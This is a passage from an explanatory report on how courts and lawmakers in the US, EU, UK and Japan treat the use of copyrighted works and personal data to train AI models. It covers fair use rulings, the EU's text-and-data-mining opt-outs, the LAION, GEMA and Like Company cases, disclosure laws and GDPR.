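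Meta won because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that he had decided only that these authors made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful in general. He wrote that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances. His view of dilution was not needed for the result, and other judges are free to ignore it.

The table gives the side that each factor favoured.

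| Factor | Ross, on appeal | Bartz, training | Bartz, pirated library | Kadrey, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| Nature of the work | Developer, slightly | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| Amount copied | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer |
| Market | Owner | Developer | Owner | Developer, for lack of evidence |
| Result | Not fair | Fair | Not fair | Fair |

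In every column, the side that won also won on the first, third and fourth factors. These factors tend to favor the same side, because a judge who finds that the copying had a new purpose will usually also accept that the developer had reason to copy whole works.

### The Copyright Office's view

The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers works and advises Congress, had endorsed the idea of dilution six weeks before these two rulings, in a May 2025 report on training. The report concluded that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if its output does not reproduce the works. It also concluded that commercial developers exceed the established limits of fair use when they copy vast numbers of works to produce content that competes with those works, especially if they obtained them illegally.

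The Copyright Office counted lost sales, lost licence fees and dilution as possible harms under the fourth fair use factor, though it acknowledged that counting dilution was new. It thought that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh against a developer but not decide the question of fair use by itself. It also rejected the comparison with human learning, reasoning that a student who copies a whole book can't claim fair use simply because he is learning from it. It advised the government to let licensing markets develop before changing the law.

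The White House dismissed the head of the Copyright Office the day after the Office's report appeared. Judges may find the report persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. In 2026, the Justice Department took a position much more favorable to developers.

### In re OpenAI

Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is hearing the case that could most clarify the law on training with web text. It combines about a dozen lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and he had not ruled by 11 November, when Hendrix described the outside briefs. Stein could also leave disputed facts to a jury. He isn't bound by the rulings in Ross, Bartz and Kadrey, which come from courts elsewhere. He must follow the appeals court in New York, which ruled against Texaco and in 2015 let Google scan millions of books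 for a search tool that displays short extracts.

OpenAI answered the publishers on 23 October in a brief summarised by PayAuthors, a site that tracks AI copyright cases. OpenAI argues that pretraining was transformative, as in Bartz and Kadrey, and that Ross was a different kind of case. It accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with the web browsing that lets ChatGPT discuss current news. It also relies on its expert's finding that ChatGPT copies articles word for word in about one conversation in a million. Microsoft makes a similar argument about training the model behind its Copilot assistant, according to Law360's *Microsoft Says Feeding Books And News To AI Is Fair Use*.

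OpenAI says it used data from Common Crawl, which has its own policy of following robots.txt. It says it filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls. It also denies training GPT-3 further on the *New York Times* Annotated Corpus, which the Linguistic Data Consortium licensed for non-commercial use.

Even if all of this is true, many of the publishers' articles could still be in the training text. Few publishers were blocking AI crawlers before 2023, a blocklist of domains misses republished copies, and a crawler can pick up some subscriber-only articles without bypassing a paywall. The *New York Times* was also among the larger sources on OpenAI's own list for GPT-2, so any blocklist OpenAI used for later models came too late for GPT-2.

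PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises the 76-page brief that the publishers filed the same day. The publishers argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles for their original purpose of delivering news to readers. They also cite the Warhol decision to argue that the copying was unjustified because the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news to develop general abilities.

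Fan's experiment, in which removing more than a thousand news publishers from the training data barely changed a small model's scores, is consistent with that admission. But the finding could also hurt the publishers. If a model performs about as well without their articles, a developer has less reason to pay for them, and the lost licence fees look smaller.

Outsiders disagree about whether those fees should count. Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that robust markets for training licences already exist, as they did for photocopying in the Texaco case. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licences bought to gain access to text or avoid a lawsuit do not prove a wider market, and that licensing content at the scale of the internet is impossible. AI companies have signed dozens of agreements with large publishers, but nobody has found a practical way to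 buy licences from millions of bloggers. A judge could therefore find that a licensing market exists for news publishers but not for most of the web.

Sag also thinks individual copyright claims are a poor fit for dilution, which he considers a speculative harm to writers as a group. He disagrees with Alsup's decision to treat the acquisition of pirated copies as a separate use. He would consider it under the fourth factor, where a developer's failure to buy lawful access may sometimes count as harm to the market. The Copyright Alliance wants judges to weigh knowing use of pirated copies heavily against fair use.

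The United States government supports OpenAI's position on training, although it is not a party to the case. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, agrees with the Justice Department's legal analysis but distrusts its motives. He warns that a ruling against training would also endanger search engines, book scanning and research that analyses large collections of text. Those uses all copy whole works, but a judge could still protect them because most do not produce text that competes with what they copied. Ross had also pointed the Third Circuit to a Justice Department statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that it did not support Ross, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. The judges ruled for Thomson Reuters soon afterwards.

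On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 briefs supporting it, including the government's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, points out that OpenAI left out the brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supports neither side. The foundation thinks training was probably fair use, but fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not. Judge Stein could divide the case in the same way.

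The publishers claim damages for each of 10.8 million works. At the normal statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes who owns millions of the articles and whether they are registered, and it objects to counting each article separately.

### Scraped pages and pirated books

The rulings in Ross, Bartz and Kadrey did not cover text crawled from open websites. Anthropic and Meta also trained on web pages, but the plaintiffs sued over books. The judges' reasoning on training probably applies to web pages too, because it concerned what a model does with text, whatever the source. The reasoning on piracy is harder to apply to free pages than to paywalled articles, because Alsup objected to Anthropic taking books that were for sale.

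Alsup's distinction between training and keeping a library could still create legal risk for web corpora. Anthropic planned to keep its library indefinitely, and the archives that Common Crawl publishes and developers download are also meant to last. A judge who followed Alsup might ask whether keeping those copies is itself fair use. Market dilution could also matter more for some web pages than for many books, because a chatbot can directly replace a recipe or a page of travel advice.

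Another open question is whether publishing a page without restrictions gives an implied licence to copy it by machine. The publishers say they never gave one and point to their terms of use, their blocks on crawlers and the lawsuits themselves. If Stein rules that the training was fair use, he may not need to answer the question, because fair use requires no licence.

Most people who write on the web are unlikely to get a ruling on their work, because American writers must register a work before they can sue over it, and few bloggers or forum users do. Registration also limited who was paid in Bartz, where there were over seven million pirated copies but only about 480,000 eligible works, although duplicates account for part of the difference. Cases will therefore come mainly from publishers and established authors, who have lawyers and registered works.

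### Why fair use is not consent

Fair use of a copyrighted work does not require the owner's permission. The Supreme Court applied this principle in a 1994 case about the rap group 2 Live Crew, which had recorded a parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" after the song's publisher refused to license it. The justices said the refusal did not count against the group.

A ruling for OpenAI would mean that training on the newspapers' articles did not infringe their copyright. It would not mean that the newspapers had consented, and they have plainly said that they do not consent. It would show even less about whether the reporters consented, since they often do not own the copyright in their articles and so have no say in the lawsuit.

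A ruling against OpenAI would not guarantee authors' consent. Developers would need licences, but they would buy them from whoever owns the rights, which is often a publisher.

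## Laws on opting out, disclosing sources and using personal data

American judges decide after the fact whether copying was fair, while the European Union set its rule in advance in Directive 2019/790, a copyright law it adopted two months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. The directive lets people copy protected works for text and data mining, which it defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to produce information such as patterns, trends and correlations. Most European disputes are about whether training a model counts as mining.

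### The European mining exceptions

Article 3 of the directive covers universities, research institutes, libraries and museums. For scientific research, they may copy anything they can lawfully access, and a publisher can't forbid this, even by contract. Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. They also need lawful access, but a rights holder can stop them from copying a work by reserving the right to mine it. For anything online, the reservation must be machine-readable.

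Under Article 4, not objecting therefore has the same effect as giving permission. A blogger who posts a recipe and never thinks about AI has reserved nothing, so a company may copy her page for mining without asking, though it would be a stretch to say that she consented. Like fair use, the exception removes the need for permission, but unlike fair use, it does not apply if the rightsholder has validly reserved the work.

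In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief paid for by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a workable compromise between requiring a licence for everything and allowing unrestricted data mining. He concedes that it needs standardised, machine-readable ways to reserve rights, and Europe still has no agreed list of them.

Based on the survey of C4's websites by Longpre and colleagues, nearly all of that corpus would stay open to mining if judges accepted only robots.txt as a valid opt-out, but almost half could be closed if they also accepted terms of service written in ordinary prose.

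A machine-readable opt-out may not bind every company. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against DPG Media and other publishers who had sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Text and data mining for AI training*, the publishers' opt-out covered only big AI companies, so it did not bind a smaller company.

### The LAION case

The most detailed rulings on opt-outs concern a photograph, but the same law applies to text. LAION, a German non-profit, publishes a free dataset of 5.85 billion image links with descriptions, which developers have used to train image generators. In 2021 LAION downloaded each picture, used software to check that the description matched, and kept only the link and accompanying details. One picture was a preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke on the site of a stock agency, whose terms barred bots and other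 automated programs.

Kneschke sued LAION and lost in Hamburg in September 2024, and again on appeal in December 2025. According to the Federal Court of Justice's summary, reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), the appeal judges agreed that LAION had copied the photograph without permission but held that both mining exceptions covered the copying. They considered comparing a picture with its description to be mining in itself, regardless of any later model training.

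The agency's ban failed because it was written in plain English. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges held that software must be able to interpret a reservation of rights. The agency's ban did not mention mining, so software would have had to infer that it covered mining, which no software could do in 2021.

On that reasoning, a refusal that was invalid in 2021 might be valid today, because language models can now read terms of service. The lower court had leaned towards accepting plain-language refusals even for 2021. Garrigues, another law firm, reads the case more strictly and says a refusal counts only if an automated process can detect and act on it without human interpretation.

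The research exception may matter even more, since rights holders can't opt out of it. The judges accepted LAION as a research organisation even though companies use its dataset, because anyone may use openly published work. *Mission without definition no more*, on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, points out that EU legislation offers little formal definition of scientific research. Other non-profits that assemble corpora could therefore try the same argument. It would not automatically protect companies that use those corpora, because a company that downloads one makes its own copy and would need Article 4 or a licence to do so.

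Another Kluwer Copyright Blog post, *Kneschke vs. LAION*, criticises the 2024 ruling for considering only whether AI pictures might compete with photographs. The judges did not ask whether free mining deprives photographers of the chance to sell training licences. American courts face much the same issue under the fourth fair use factor.

The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that examining one picture with one caption isn't data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a model example of data mining, according to AFP (2026), in *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The presiding judge said that the court would have to refer any open question of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the judges as poised to do so. The decision is due on 17 December, according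 to *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), from the German news site Zeitgeistish.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and a children's song about Christmas baking. All nine were in OpenAI's training data. GEMA's lawyers turned off web search and asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were. ChatGPT produced altered but recognisable versions of the lyrics.

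On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled mostly for GEMA in its case against OpenAI. The published judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), treats memorised lyrics as a copy stored in the model, even though training scatters the words across the model's parameters and nobody can locate them as a separate record. The judges inferred memorisation by comparing the original lyrics with the model's answers to simple prompts. They held OpenAI responsible for those answers because users had not provoked them with elaborate requests.

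The judges also held that the mining exception covers copies made while building a corpus, but not copies made by training the model, because training does more than prepare for mining. They ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in two of its models and in ChatGPT's answers, to disclose the related revenue, and to pay damages.

If higher courts agree, a developer will need a licence for memorised text even when the owner never opted out. Models mostly memorise famous, much-quoted works, so a hit songwriter would be more likely to have a claim than an obscure blogger.

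*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, argues that the Munich judges mistook a side effect for copying. It treats both collecting a corpus and training on it as mining, and memorisation as an unintended error. A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London had decided that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because its weights did not store them. The two decisions rest on different evidence and different law, so they don't flatly contradict each other.

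GEMA's case against OpenAI was on appeal before Munich's higher regional court in April 2026, when the law professor Förster (2026) gave the lecture *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. GEMA won again in the lower court in July 2026, when LG München I (2026) ruled against the music generator Suno and extended its order to training copies made in the United States. The extension is bold because copyright normally applies country by country and many developers train their models in America.

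### Like Company v. Google

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, the Hungarian publisher Like Company sued over answers from Google's chatbot Gemini and over the alleged use of its articles for training. It relied on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, not on copyright. A user had asked Gemini to summarise the publisher's story, on a free news site, about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts that Gemini added a special pool, with dimensions, and local critics, none of which were in the article.

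On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union on how to decide the case. Advocates General give independent opinions that often persuade the judges but do not bind them. Szpunar recommended rejecting the training questions as hypothetical, since nothing showed that Google had trained on the articles and training is not an online use of a press publication. He answered them anyway, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In his view the mining exception generally allows training on protected works. He warns in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that some of these answers are provisional.

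Szpunar attached two conditions (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). Developers may not take text from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get around technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. He accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid reservations. He would also accept terms of service if current crawlers can reliably understand them, which is more generous to site owners than the Hamburg appeal ruling on 2021 software.

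He thinks anyone is free to repeat facts, including in chatbot answers. But Google could infringe if Gemini reached an article unlawfully, for example by evading a paywall, or repeated its wording so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original. He also rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free implicitly license chatbots to reuse them. This weakens the broader claim that open publication implies permission, although he was discussing chatbot answers, not training.

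Other lawyers dispute Szpunar's reading of the exception. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) relies partly on the three-step test in international law, which limits exceptions to special cases that don't conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. Szpunar considered this test and found that it did not require a narrower reading. Schrepel's objection in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026) is more practical. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found to be true. This matters because an opt-out is worth little to publishers that can't afford to use it.

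The judges have begun deliberating but have set no date for a judgment. They could follow Szpunar's advice and say nothing binding about training, which would leave the Munich and Hamburg courts' disagreement unresolved.

### What developers must publish

A rights holder who has opted out still needs a way to check whether a developer complied. Szpunar points to the EU's 2024 AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for respecting copyright, including opt-outs, and to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. California passed its own disclosure law, AB 2013, in 2024.

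| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | 1 January 2026 |
| Websites | Top 10% of scraped domains, by amount of content | Sources or owners of datasets, in summary form |
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | Number of data points, which may be a range or estimate |
| Rights | Whether the developer bought licences, and how it respects opt-outs | Whether the data includes protected works, and whether the developer bought or licensed it |
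| Personal data | Whether the developer used its own users' data | Whether the data includes personal information |

European developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before the duty began. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to overturn it, arguing that it forces developers to give away trade secrets. A federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continues.

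The template's ranges for text are very wide. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would cover both GPT-3's 300 billion tokens and DCLM-Baseline's 3.8 trillion. The list of domains is more useful. For a crawl as broad as C4, with 15.7 million domains, it would contain about 1.6 million names. But small sites would usually be left off the list, and smaller developers may list fewer domains. A developer that used a public dataset such as Common Crawl can name the dataset instead of the sites in it.

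Published statements vary in how specific they are. Hugging Face's European summary for SmolLM3, a small open model, names public datasets that include FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. Anyone can download those and search for a particular page. OpenAI's and Anthropic's Californian statements describe broad kinds of source, such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users, without listing the websites the companies crawled. A novelist could learn from them that the training data probably includes copyrighted text, but not whether it includes her book. Orr's doubts about such summaries, mentioned earlier, seem justified for the companies with the most users.

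### Personal data

Copyright protects the owner of a text, while data protection law protects the people the text describes. A newspaper can license an article about a man's bankruptcy, but it can't waive his rights over the information. Using openly licensed text doesn't avoid data protection law either, because a Wikipedia biography contains as much personal data as a scraped one. Data protection law also covers facts about identifiable people, which copyright doesn't protect.

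Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a legal basis for using personal data. One is consent, which has to be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. Developers could not collect consent from everyone mentioned in a web crawl, so they rely on another basis, legitimate interests. They must then show that their aim is lawful, that they need the data to achieve it, and that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim.

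The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, issued an opinion on AI models in December 2024. It accepted that legitimate interests can justify training on personal data, but only after a case-by-case assessment. The Board told regulators to consider whether people could reasonably have expected their data to be used this way, even if the data was public. Developers can strengthen their case by removing personal details, letting people object before training starts, and skipping sites that refuse scraping in robots.txt. The Board also said that trained models are not automatically anonymous. A developer has to show that personal data is very unlikely to be extracted from the model, and memorisation tests can help show this.

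Judges had an early chance to apply these ideas to Meta's use of its users' posts. Meta had paused its plans in 2024 at the Irish regulator's request. In April 2025 it announced that it would train on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU unless they objected through an online form. A German consumer organisation asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused in May 2025 after a summary examination. The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and that no less intrusive way to pursue it would be equally effective. They also gave weight to users' ability to object or make their posts private. Meta began training a few days later.

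Here too, silence counted as acceptance, though Meta had at least notified its users and given them a form to object. People whose names are scraped from ordinary web pages seldom get notice or a form. Someone who appears in a friend's public post has little control over whether the friend objects.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the regulation to state expressly that developers may rely on legitimate interests for AI, subject to the usual balancing against individuals' rights and interests and an unconditional right to object. The proposal would also allow some sensitive data, such as information about health, to remain if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the changes become law.

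### Britain and Japan

The United Kingdom left the EU without adopting the 2019 directive. Its mining exception, from 2014, covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. This requirement may have little effect on companies that train elsewhere. During the London trial, Getty dropped its claim over the training of Stable Diffusion because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

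In December 2024 the UK government proposed an opt-out rule much like Article 4. Of the people who answered its online questionnaire, 3% supported that plan and 88% wanted to require developers to get a licence in every case. Respondents chose to take part and many worked in the creative industries, so the figures don't measure public opinion, but they made the plan hard to defend. Parliament then required the government to report on copyright and AI and to assess the economic effects of its options. When the government published both documents in March 2026, it said it no longer had a preferred option, so the 2014 law still stands.

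Japan has gone furthest in allowing copying without the owner's consent. Since January 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has let anyone, including a company, copy works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the works express. Owners cannot opt out, but the law does not allow copying that would unreasonably harm their interests. Guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 gives the example of copying a database that its owner sells for analysis. According to the same guidance, an owner's objection does not by itself amount to such harm. A novelist who simply doesn't want a model trained on her books therefore has almost no protection in Japan.
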